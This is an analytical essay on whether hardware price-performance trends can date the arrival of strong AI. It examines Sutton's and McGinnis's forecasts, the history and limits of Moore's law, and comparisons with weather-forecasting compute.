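# Moore's law and the timing of strong AI

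## The argument from Moore's law to strong AI

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel. Price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, matters more for artificial intelligence (AI). It has also grown exponentially for decades, and writers on AI often call this trend Moore's law too. Many AI methods work better with more computation, so some researchers have predicted the date of strong AI by extending the price trend to the point where enough computation for a human-like mind becomes affordable.

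Strong AI, also called human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine with the general problem-solving ability of a human. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. Compute is the amount of computation used or available, measured in operations such as additions and multiplications.

Chips are an enabling technology for AI, one whose improvement makes progress possible in a field that did not produce it. Manufacturers made chips cheaper mostly to sell them to offices, households and telephone makers. AI researchers got faster machines every few years without having to develop them.

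### Sutton's case

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, gave the plainest version of the argument in his talk *Creating Human-level AI*. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial, error and reward. He gave the talk in San Juan on 3 January 2015, according to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

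He first asked whether human-level AI is possible at all. He answered with an unqualified yes, though his argument depends on the premise in his slide: "If people are biological machines, then eventually we will reverse engineer them." He argued that engineers could then surely improve on the original, because they have materials that evolution lacked and can try things much faster.

He was a little less sure that human-level AI would actually be developed, and put the probability at about 90%. Humanity might destroy itself first. Otherwise, he expected economic incentives to favour each small step towards it, with too many independent actors for anyone to forbid it.

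For the date he offered what he called an educated guess:

- a 25% chance by 2030
- a 50% chance by 2040
- a 10% chance of never

Sutton then showed a chart that the roboticist Hans Moravec had drawn in 1998, with the caption that computer power per $1,000 doubles every 18 months. He labelled it Moore's law, but it shows price-performance. No slide derives the probabilities from the chart.

Sutton's target also differs somewhat from strong AI as defined above. He meant the moment when people understand the principles of intelligence well enough to design beings as intelligent as themselves. People could build a machine that matches a human at every problem with little idea how it works. That machine would be strong AI, but it probably would not meet Sutton's target. Cheaper computation plainly helps people build capable machines, but it is less clear how much it helps them understand those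 machines.

### Why compute should matter so much

A price curve for computers can be used to predict progress in AI only if that progress follows compute. Sutton's evidence that it does is historical. His slides list four fields in which researchers had thought human ideas were the key: chess, the board game Go, language processing and recognizing objects in images. In each, he argued, the winning method turned out to be large-scale search or learning from large amounts of data. He also extended a trend line in Go to predict a computer world champion in 2025.

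In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) generalized the pattern, arguing that in the long run, general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. He attributed this ultimately to the exponentially falling cost per unit of computation, which he treated as the general form of Moore's law.

Sutton described a mismatch between the length of a research project and the time over which compute grows. If the compute available at a given price doubles every 18 months, it grows only fourfold over a three-year project. A researcher who wants results within that time does well to treat compute as fixed and add expert knowledge to the program. Over fifteen years, however, compute grows about a thousandfold, and methods that can use the extra compute overtake those that cannot. Sutton added that hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder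 to scale up later.

Speech recognition is one of his examples. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their programs. Others used hidden Markov models, statistical models that did far more computation and relied less on such knowledge. The statistical methods won. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of adjustable weights, later used even less built-in knowledge and even more computation.

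In a talk in Toronto in October 2016, Richard Sutton attributed at least half of the progress in AI to the long improvement in hardware, according to Synced's report *Richard Sutton*. This is a judgement, since he offered no measurement to support it, and it leaves room for a large contribution from something else. In the same talk, he called a method scalable to the extent that its performance is proportional to the compute it receives.

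Sutton's history is good evidence that compute was necessary for the successes he describes, but weak evidence that it was sufficient. He picked fields in which a scalable method eventually displaced hand-built ones, which excluded any field where no scalable method had yet been found. He acknowledges in his account of speech recognition that success required someone to find a way to use cheap computation well. The falling price of computation does not determine when someone will find one.

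In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Richard Sutton*, Sutton described the bitter lesson as an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

### McGinnis's three premises

The law professor John McGinnis had analyzed the same argument five years before Sutton's talk. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he wrote that strong AI depends on three premises, which concern functionalism, hardware and software.

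Functionalism is the view that thinking is separate from the material that does it, so that a computer could in principle think as a brain does. Sutton's "biological machines" expresses roughly the same idea. McGinnis took up the best-known objection, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the characters. Searle argued that the person could answer correctly without understanding any Chinese. McGinnis replied, as others had, that the whole system of person plus rules does understand Chinese. The dispute matters less to a forecast of strong AI than it may seem to, because a room that really could answer any question as well as a Chinese speaker would have the ability in question, whether or not anything in it understood.

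The hardware premise is that computers will have the capacity to mimic human thought. McGinnis expected them to match the brain between 2025 and 2030 if the trend held, and found it hard to believe that they would fail to do so by the middle of the century. He also cited a projection that computers would become a million times more powerful in thirty years, which is about twenty doublings, or one every 18 months, the same rate as Sutton's. He trusted the trend because computing power had kept growing as electromechanical machines, vacuum tubes and single transistors each gave way to a successor.

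On software, McGinnis admitted "daunting challenges" and answered them with examples. Computers had been able to beat the best chess players since 1997, and computer-driven cars could find their way through city traffic. He thought it natural for AI to start with formal, predictable problems and move on to messier ones. This is a reasonable expectation, but unlike the hardware premise, it comes with no doubling time or date. McGinnis claimed to have shown only that strong AI is "quite plausible".

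Sutton's view of AI history suggests where the software for strong AI could come from. If general methods keep improving as compute grows, programmers do not have to write down the contents of a mind, and software will improve more or less in step with hardware. This argument is weaker the more general methods remain to be discovered.

### Three claims to keep apart

Sutton's case runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

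- AI depends on compute so heavily, and compute improves so regularly, that AI is unlike other sciences.
- Strong AI will very probably come.
- The date of strong AI is uncertain, but it can be bounded, in the sense that one can name a span of years and defend a probability for it.

AI could depend heavily on compute and still stall short of human ability. Strong AI could be almost certain in the long run, simply because brains exist and people keep trying, but that would not help us predict the decade in which it arrives. A hardware trend might closely bound the date when one kind of machine becomes possible, even if nobody ever pays to build it. Evidence for one of these claims does not automatically support the others.

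### The dating formula

Forecasts of the hardware kind share one piece of arithmetic. Let C0 be the compute available today, at time t0, and let d be the doubling time. At a later time t the available compute is

C(t) = C0 × 2^((t − t0)/d)

Now suppose that some amount of compute, C*, is enough for strong AI. This is the compute threshold. Setting C(t) equal to C* and solving for the date gives

T = t0 + d × log2(C*/C0)

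The logarithm counts how many doublings separate today's compute from the threshold, and d converts doublings into years.

Sutton made a calculation of this kind in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed, his former student, had founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build a continually learning mind with a trillion parameters (adjustable weights) that runs on 20 watts. Sutton reasoned that doubling every 18 months gives a factor of 100 in ten years, so if such a mind could run on 2,000 watts today, it could run on 20 watts by then. His arithmetic is correct, since a factor of 100 takes 6.6 doublings, or almost exactly ten years.

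The method is appealing because the predicted date depends on the logarithm of C*, so a large error in C* need not make the forecast worthless. Nobody knows C*, and estimates of it can easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. An error of that size is about ten doublings, which shifts the date by 15 years if the doubling time is 18 months and by 25 years if it is 30 months.

| Error in the compute threshold | Doublings | Shift in the date, 18-month doubling | Shift in the date, 30-month doubling |
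|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 5 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 15 years | 25 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 | 30 years | 50 years |

A forecaster can therefore know very little about the brain or future algorithms and still arrive at a date in the right century. This is a strength of the method, and it explains why forecasters keep returning to it.

The forecast is not protected in the same way from errors in the other inputs. The doubling time multiplies the number of doublings needed, so if hardware progress slows, the wait lengthens in proportion, and the delay is longest for the most distant thresholds. Today's compute, C0, depends on the budget. Sutton's chart gives the power of a $1,000 computer. A project with a billion dollars can buy a million times as much, which is twenty doublings, or thirty years on an 18-month trend. Two people who agree on the threshold and the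 trend could therefore give dates a generation apart if one is thinking of a desktop machine and the other of a national project.

The formula also rests on two assumptions that more careful inputs would not remove. The first is that a threshold exists. For a given method, it may be that no amount of compute is enough. The Oak Lab founders think that current AI has a gap of this sort. When a trained neural network updates all its weights on one new example, it tends to lose what it learned before, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Running the same algorithm on a faster chip would not reduce the forgetting. Javed called what is missing for continual learning "absolutely an algorithmic gap". Sutton thinks the forgetting can be cured with a better algorithm, one that has a separate learning rate for every weight and a steady supply of fresh random units.

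The other assumption is that the software is ready when the hardware is. If S is the year when a suitable method becomes available, strong AI arrives in the later of T and S, and the formula does not give S. T may not even be the earliest possible date, because the threshold C* depends on the method. A gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a program needs less compute for the same performance, lowers C* and brings T forward. Javed made this dependence explicit when he said that the 20-watt mind could be possible in five to ten years "with the right algorithms", whereas Sutton's calculation covers only the hardware.

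### Where Sutton's probabilities come from

The formula gives one date for each threshold. Assigning a probability to each date, as Sutton did, requires a probability for each threshold, which cannot be derived from the price curve.

It is possible to work backwards and see what he would have had to believe. From January 2015 to the start of 2030 is 15 years, or ten doublings at 18 months each. To the start of 2040 is 25 years, or nearly 17 doublings. If hardware were the only thing holding strong AI back, his figures would amount to this:

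- a 25% chance that strong AI needs at most about 1,000 times the compute that $1,000 bought in 2015
- another 25% chance that it needs between 1,000 and 100,000 times as much
- a 40% chance that it needs more than that, but will still come
- a 10% chance that it never comes

With a doubling time of 30 months, the same dates would correspond to factors of only 64 and about 1,000, so the same probabilities would reflect quite different beliefs about how hard the problem is.

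A bell curve over the number of doublings reproduces the figures if the 10% for never is set aside. It is centred at about 43,000 times the compute of 2015, and roughly two thirds of it lies between 75 times and 24 million times. About one twentieth of it falls below the compute that $1,000 already bought in 2015. In those cases the hardware already existed when Sutton spoke and only the software was missing, so even this reading depends partly on software.

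Sutton's 10% probability that strong AI never arrives cannot come from the curve, because compute that keeps doubling eventually passes any finite threshold. Strong AI would fail to arrive only if there were a catastrophe, a lasting ban or an end to the growth of computing, or if nobody ever found the method. Sutton named catastrophe and thought a ban unlikely to succeed. His 90% probability that strong AI does arrive is a judgement about people and institutions, combined with a judgement about difficulty. Both may be good judgements, since he had worked on AI for more than 35 years, but the doubling time of computers is not evidence for either of them.

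His later statements fit this reading. Synced's report on the Toronto talk gave a 40% chance by 2040, compared with 50% in the 2015 slides; the other two figures were the same. In March 2025, in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*, he again gave a 25% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2040, as computing power becomes cheaper. By then, ten of the fifteen years to 2030 had passed without producing the AI he was looking for. Keeping the 25% estimate meant assigning all of it to the remaining five years, so he had in effect become more optimistic about the near term.

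By July 2026 the near-term figure had dropped. The Chinese journalist Jin (金, 2026), in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*, quoted Sutton's standard prediction as 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, now for the point at which humans understand intelligence at a deep level. The passage of time explains most of the drop. Sutton would rule out every date before mid-2026, since he reckons that large language models (networks trained to predict text) amount to about a quarter of intelligence. Removing those dates from the bell curve above lowers the chance by 2030 from 25% to about 9%. The chance by 2040 should also have fallen, to about 39%, but he kept it at 50%.

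In an interview on the same day, which Jin (金, 2026) published as *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, Sutton repeated that computing power doubles every 18 months and insisted that intelligence and computation are different things. He gave 2040 as the industry's median estimate for general intelligence, and said it could come ten years earlier or twenty years later. At that doubling rate, the thirty years between the earliest and latest dates correspond to a millionfold difference in the computing power required.

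## Moore's law as a forecast, 1965 to 2026

A date from the dating formula can be no more reliable than the doubling time used to calculate it, which forecasters take from the history of computer hardware. Moore's law, the best-known part of that history, began as a forecast with a number and a deadline, so its accuracy can be checked.

### The forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Moore was directing research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, when he asked in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but a larger circuit is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. The cost per component was therefore lowest at an intermediate size, which was about 50 components in 1965. Moore estimated that this number had roughly doubled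 every year. He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 in 1975.

According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, and extended it eleven more years.

The forecast came true. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that the complexity of chips had approximately doubled every year since their introduction. His example for 1975, a memory chip holding 16,384 bits, was a favorable one because memory is a regular grid, which designers can pack more densely than a processor.

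Moore, by then at Intel, also attributed part of the growth to larger chips and the finer lines on them. He attributed the rest to "device and circuit cleverness", mostly better use of space that earlier designs had wasted.

| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverness | about 100 | 6.6 |
| Together | about 65,000 | 16 |

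Cleverness had contributed the most, but Moore thought it might yield at most another factor of four. The other two sources alone multiply to a factor of 640 over sixteen years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. He predicted that the pace would slow to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade. People now call this version Moore's law. It rests on better evidence than the first because Moore had examined what was producing the trend and noticed that one part was about to stop.

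The second forecast has held up well for much longer than Moore could reasonably have expected. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, collects data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and the Pentium of 1995 had nearly 5 million, which is eleven doublings in 24 years, or one every 2.2 years. From Intel's 80386 chip of 1985, transistor counts rose 16,000-fold in 25 years, or one doubling every 1.8 years. Growth then slowed. By 2018 Intel's microprocessors had about a fifteenth of the transistors that doubling every two years would have produced. After more than four decades, they were about four doublings, or roughly eight years, behind the forecast.

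### Density, speed and price

For about thirty years, people could also treat Moore's law as a law about speed, because smaller transistors switched faster without making the chip hotter. Moore pointed out this effect in 1965. It is called Dennard scaling after the engineer Robert Dennard, who set out the rules for it in 1974.

The power that a switching transistor uses is proportional to

C × V² × f

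where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second. Suppose that a new generation of chips shrinks every length to 0.7 times its old value. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area. If capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values and the frequency rises by a factor of 1.4, each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half the power it used before. Twice the transistors at half the power give the same heat per square millimetre, and the chip runs 40% faster.

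This depends on the voltage coming down. If it stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation. Manufacturers then have to limit the frequency or leave part of the chip idle.

Voltage stopped falling because engineers had difficulty reducing it below one volt, and the insulating layer under the transistor's gate leaked badly once it was less than about seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). Even before then, Dennard's rules had held only loosely. Danowitz and colleagues found that voltage had fallen roughly with the square root of feature size, much more slowly than the rules required, and that heat per unit of area rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005. They date the stall in clock frequencies to about 2000, while The Shape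 of Code dates it to 2007.

From then on the three trends diverged. Transistor counts kept growing, clock frequencies hardly moved, and designers used the extra transistors to add processor cores. More cores speed up a program only to the extent that its work can be split among them. If 1% of the work has to run in sequence, 64 cores speed the program up about 39 times, and no number of cores can speed it up more than 100 times.

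The end of Dennard scaling hurt most ordinary software much more than it hurt AI. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of small processing units can share that work. Graphics processors (GPUs), which manufacturers had developed for drawing images, already had such units.

Intel's *Press Kit* includes a condition in Moore's law, that the doubling should come "with minimal rise in cost". Without it, a chip could have twice the transistors at twice the price, and buyers would get no more transistors per dollar. The condition has mostly held. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, a period that spans the end of Dennard scaling. A forecast based on price-performance can therefore hold even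 if one of the trends behind it fails, provided that engineers find another way to improve their products.

### Who paid for the doublings

Moore's law began as an observation in 1965 but soon became a target. The Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies expected their engineers to deliver whatever breakthroughs were needed to keep up with it that year. From the 1990s the industry also published shared roadmaps, which mattered because no company makes a chip alone. A new printing machine is of little use until other firms have the light-sensitive coatings, masks and test equipment it needs. A common timetable let each supplier invest expecting the others to be ready.

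Keeping to the timetable took steadily more research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat a technology's growth rate as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth had been roughly steady, so each researcher's productivity must have fallen by about the same factor. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the paper, gave the decline as about 6.8% a year. At that rate, productivity halves about every ten years, so the industry has to double its research effort each decade to keep the same pace.

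At one doubling every two years, a 6.8% annual decline in research productivity means that each doubling takes about 15% more research than the one before. Suppose that the number of researchers stays fixed, and that halving their number would double the time a given amount of research takes. If the next doubling takes two years, the one after it takes 2.3 years, and the tenth takes seven. Ten doublings would then take about 40 years instead of 20. The real figure could differ a good deal, since research does not divide up so neatly, but a forecaster who extends the old doubling time is assuming that research spending will keep rising every year.

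This makes Moore's law look more like a plan than a law. However, money and a plan are not enough. Nuclear power had the backing of governments and large companies, yet its electricity became two or three times more expensive in the United States over the decades. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that forecasts of its cost were consistently too low by a factor of about three. Solar panels appeared at about the same time, and their price per watt fell 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013. Physics left a great deal of room for improvement in both solar panels and chips. Moore's law is probably best understood as a plan that worked because this room existed and because each cheaper generation of chips attracted enough new buyers to pay for the next.

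### How far ahead a cost trend can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond wanted error bars for forecasts of this kind. Let y(t) be the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t. They assume that

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Shocks are permanent in this model, so the industry does not make up for a bad year later on. Fitting a straight line through the data, the more usual method, treats each shock as a passing departure from the line. It therefore makes the distant future look more certain than it is.

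To forecast τ years ahead, one estimates the drift from m past yearly changes and extends it. The variance of the error is then roughly

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the brackets comes from the shocks that accumulate before the target date. The τ²/m comes from estimating the drift from limited data, since a small error in the yearly rate grows with every year of the forecast. With only five past changes and a horizon of 20 years, that error contributes 80 to the bracket and the future shocks contribute 20. With a longer history, the shocks make up a larger share of the total.

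They tested the formula on historical data by forecasting from various past dates as if later costs were unknown. They began with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, acrylic fibre and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

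The likely reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this carry-over between years and set it to 0.63, the value that best matched the errors, so part of the final agreement comes from that fitting. A direct estimate from the individual technologies gave only 0.25, which their tests rejected. For forecasts more than eleven years ahead, they found some sign that progress had been slightly slower than predicted, although few of their records were long enough to show it.

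For this test, Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide which ones had improved, and dropped the other thirteen. A forecaster at the time could not have done this. The results therefore show how far an improving technology strays from its trend, but are little help in judging the risk that an apparent trend isn't real. This weakness matters more for a new technology than for chips.

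Their data on transistors make a good worked example. The record covers 38 years, so m is 37. The drift is −0.50 a year, which means that cost fell by 39% a year and halved every 1.4 years, and σ is 0.24. For a forecast 20 years ahead:

- The central forecast is that cost falls by a factor of e^(0.50 × 20), or about 22,000.
- The simple formula gives a variance of 0.24² × (20 + 400/37), or 1.77. The standard deviation is 1.33, so the 95% range extends a factor of 14 to either side.
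- With the carry-over of 0.63, the standard deviation rises to 1.81 and the factor to 35. The fall in cost then lies between about 600-fold and 770,000-fold.

At this rate of progress, an uncertainty of a factor of 35 amounts to only seven years, and a thousandfold error in the compute threshold would shift the forecast date by 14 years. For a technology with a record this long, ordinary noise in the hardware trend is a smaller problem than not knowing how much compute strong AI needs.

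A forecaster also has to choose what to measure, and this choice can matter more than the noise. TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* puts the decline in cost per transistor during the industry's best years at 20–30% a year. Over 20 years that compounds to a 90-fold to 1,250-fold fall, and most of this range lies below the 95% range from Farmer and Lafond's data. Both ranges describe the cost of a transistor, but they evidently come from different records, and the formula does not determine which record to use.

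### Better chips and more chips

For AI, the relevant figures are now those for specialized AI chips. In *Chip performance per dollar*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the performance buyers received for each dollar spent on these chips grew 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, after inflation. The range of uncertainty is wide, from 36% to 66% a year. At 49%, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, a little more slowly than the 18 months Sutton assumed.

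Three years is a short record, but a nine-year comparison gives the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did at its release in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times higher, a doubling every 1.7 years.

The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, took over the market. A forecaster who fitted a trend in the summer of 2024 would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped, while one who used only the following eighteen months of data would have predicted a thousandfold gain in ten years.

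Total compute is growing much faster than its price is falling. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. Growth has already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown but cannot distinguish them from chance, or from a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

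Only part of this growth comes from technological progress. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute every year and total compute grows 2.5-fold, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures show the same split over a longer period, with spending on the chips it tracks rising from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

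| Growth in the compute sold per quarter | Total | From more compute per dollar | From more dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2025 | 40 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| Recent yearly rate | 2.5 times | 1.49 times | 1.7 times |

Between 2023 and 2025, better value for money produced a little over one doubling, and extra spending produced four. Most of the growth came from buying more hardware, although the number of chips grew less than spending did because newer chips cost more apiece.

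Growth in spending has to slow long before ten years have passed. At 1.7 times a year, starting from $60 billion a quarter, spending would by then exceed $40 trillion a year, which is more than the whole American economy produces today. If spending stopped growing, compute sold per quarter would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months, and ten doublings would take 17 years instead of seven and a half. Genewein and colleagues point out that even if investment stopped growing, better hardware and more efficient algorithms would continue to make a given AI task cheaper.

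The fall in costs depends partly on the spending, though. Chip makers now design their most advanced products for AI companies rather than for offices and households, so a collapse in AI spending would probably also slow the research that improves chips.

### How close the physical limit is

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives one of the most detailed arguments that hardware is approaching a limit. Its definition of transformative AGI is more demanding than strong AI, because the machine must do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a human. The paper multiplies ten estimates to reach a 0.4% probability of such AI by 2043. The lowest estimate is a 16% chance that running it would cost less than $25 an hour.

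They estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less efficient than brains in both cost and energy. They expected at most a 100-fold improvement within 15 years, because the transistor has no real successor and its energy use is close to known physical bounds. Sanders had done his doctoral research on possible ways around one of those bounds. At room temperature, the voltage on the gate of an ordinary transistor has to change by at least 60 millivolts to change the current tenfold, so a transistor that runs on a very low voltage cannot switch off properly and leaks current.

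Chips were still some distance from that bound. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) put the lower limit for the supply voltage at around 200 millivolts, a fifth of the voltage then in use. Switching energy scales with the square of the voltage, so reaching the limit would reduce it by a factor of 25. But transistors become much slower at such voltages, so chip makers could not get the full saving without giving up speed.

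The record since 2023 does not yet show who is right. Two orders of magnitude in 15 years is 36% a year, which equals the bottom of Epoch AI's range. At that rate, performance per dollar would have grown 2.3-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025, and it actually grew 2.5-fold. The cost figures also do not test the bound on energy, where the argument from physics is strongest.

Some of the progress chip makers advertise comes from using shorter numbers. A chip that works with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can do more operations per second, but chip makers cannot keep shortening the numbers many times. Shorter numbers do not explain Epoch AI's trend, because Epoch multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so halving the bits and doubling the speed counts as no progress.

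Most engineers who expect the improvement to continue expect it to come from sources other than shrinking transistors. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam* notes that Samsung, TSMC and Intel all plan several more generations of smaller transistors, although one engineer it quotes expects shrinking to level off eventually. TechInsights looks to stacking transistors vertically and joining several small chips in one package. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) expect large gains from better software, algorithms and chip architecture, but describe them as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. In Farmer and Lafond's terms, uneven gains mean a larger σ, which makes the forecast less certain even if the average pace holds.

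Prices could also fall without any advance in physics. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025. Much of the gap is probably profit margin, because Epoch AI bases the cost of Google's chips on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and the cost of Nvidia's chips on what Nvidia charges its customers. If competition eliminated the whole gap, buyers would get a one-time gain equal to a little over two years of progress at the current rate.

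The disagreement shifts a hardware forecast for the next fifteen years or so by only about four years. Growth of 49% a year gives a 400-fold improvement over that time, two doublings more than the 100-fold that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed. The disagreement matters far more if transistors can never deliver enough compute for strong AI at an affordable price. Strong AI would then have to wait for larger budgets or for algorithms that need less compute.

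## Weather forecasting, genome sequencing and fusion compared with AI

AI is one of several fields that have had exponential trends behind them, although Sutton treats it as a special case that advances because computers do. Weather forecasters run their models on the same kinds of chips as AI researchers. For some years, the price of DNA sequencing fell much faster than the price of computing. Fusion physicists doubled the main measure of their progress about every 20 months for a quarter of a century, and they knew early on what level it had to reach.

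### Weather forecasting

Weather centres forecast by simulation. A program divides the atmosphere into boxes, fills them with values for temperature, pressure, wind and humidity based on observations, and uses the laws of physics to calculate how these values change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast day. In 2015 the most detailed model at ECMWF, the European weather centre, covered the globe with two million columns of air and simulated ten days in 1,440 ten-minute steps.

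Progress in weather forecasting is easy to measure because forecasts can be checked against the actual weather every day. Meteorologists compare the predicted pattern of air pressure with the observed one, after subtracting what is normal for the place and season, and call a forecast useful if the correlation is above 60%. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, estimate that forecasts improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Over the same period, the compute used for forecasting grew about tenfold every five years, or doubled about every 18 months, the rate Sutton assumed for AI. Each extra day of useful forecast therefore came with about a hundred times as much compute.

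Forecasting takes so much computation partly because of the boxes. Halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that ECMWF's boxes shrank from 210 kilometres across in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. By the eightfold rule, that change alone takes about 13,000 times as much computation. Growing tenfold every five years, computing power would have increased about 25 million times over those 37 years, so forecasters had plenty left for other improvements, such as running each forecast 50 times from slightly different starting points.

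The atmosphere is also chaotic, which means that small errors in the starting state grow until they swamp the forecast. As a simplified model, suppose that the error starts at e and doubles every k days, and that a forecast stops being useful when the error reaches E. The useful range in days is then

R = k × log2(E/e)

Halving the starting error adds k days to the forecast range, whether the range is already three days or ten. The range therefore depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so large improvements in accuracy extend it only a little. The dating formula also contains a logarithm, which makes large errors in the compute threshold tolerable. In the real atmosphere, errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow fastest, which sets limits that no computer can remove. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at one to two weeks for severe weather and about a month for large-scale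 patterns.

Faster computers explain only part of the gains in weather forecasting. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has more ocean and fewer weather stations, used to be clearly worse than those for the northern. They caught up after 1999, when forecasters had a better method for feeding satellite data into their models. That method had taken more than ten years to develop.

Bauer and colleagues also describe a poor six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014. A rerun that kept the atmosphere over the tropical eastern Pacific close to its observed state roughly halved the error over Europe. The original forecast went wrong largely because that region has so few wind measurements, which a faster computer would not have supplied.

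### What ten times the compute buys

Bauer and colleagues thought it difficult to divide the credit for better forecasts, because better physics, better data and better methods each make the others more useful. Thompson and colleagues tried to measure the part played by compute, in weather forecasting and in four other fields. For each field they collected records of performance and of the compute used, and fitted a straight line:

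performance = a + b × log10(compute)

The number b is the gain that goes with ten times as much compute.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting (US weather agency, NOAA) | Temperature error three days ahead | 0.33 °F less | 94% | 22 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |
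| Protein folding | Match to the measured structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |

Protein folding here means predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Elo is a rating scale for players, on which a player rated 240 points higher than an opponent wins about 80% of the available game points.

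In every field, compute had to grow exponentially for performance to grow linearly. Compute grew by 38% a year in chess and by 51% a year at NOAA. At NOAA's rate, compute increases tenfold in about five and a half years, which reduces forecast error by a third of a degree. The average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

The percentages of variation explained are less informative than they look. Two quantities that both rise steadily for decades will match closely whatever the cause. Satellites and the physics in the models improved over the same years as the computers, and the fitted line includes their effects in compute's contribution. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this, since they count the algorithm changes needed to use the extra compute as part of that contribution.

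Thompson and colleagues cite engineering practice to argue that more compute caused the improvements. NOAA can test what a computer twice as fast would achieve by giving its current one two hours for a job that must normally finish in one, and it uses such tests in its funding requests. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of these systems would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on compute that didn't help. Both arguments are good evidence that compute helps, but we can't tell from them how much of the past improvement it produced.

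The oil result deserves little weight. It rests on BP alone, because Thompson and colleagues left out ExxonMobil, Total and Chevron, whose records were too sparse or too erratic. BP's compute rose about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. If each factor of ten had added 43 percentage points, as the analysis estimates, that growth would have added more than 200 points to a success rate that cannot exceed 100. In the same analysis, the increasing difficulty of drilling lowers the success rate by 14 points a year, which would have subtracted even more over the period. The fit apparently could not separate the two trends.

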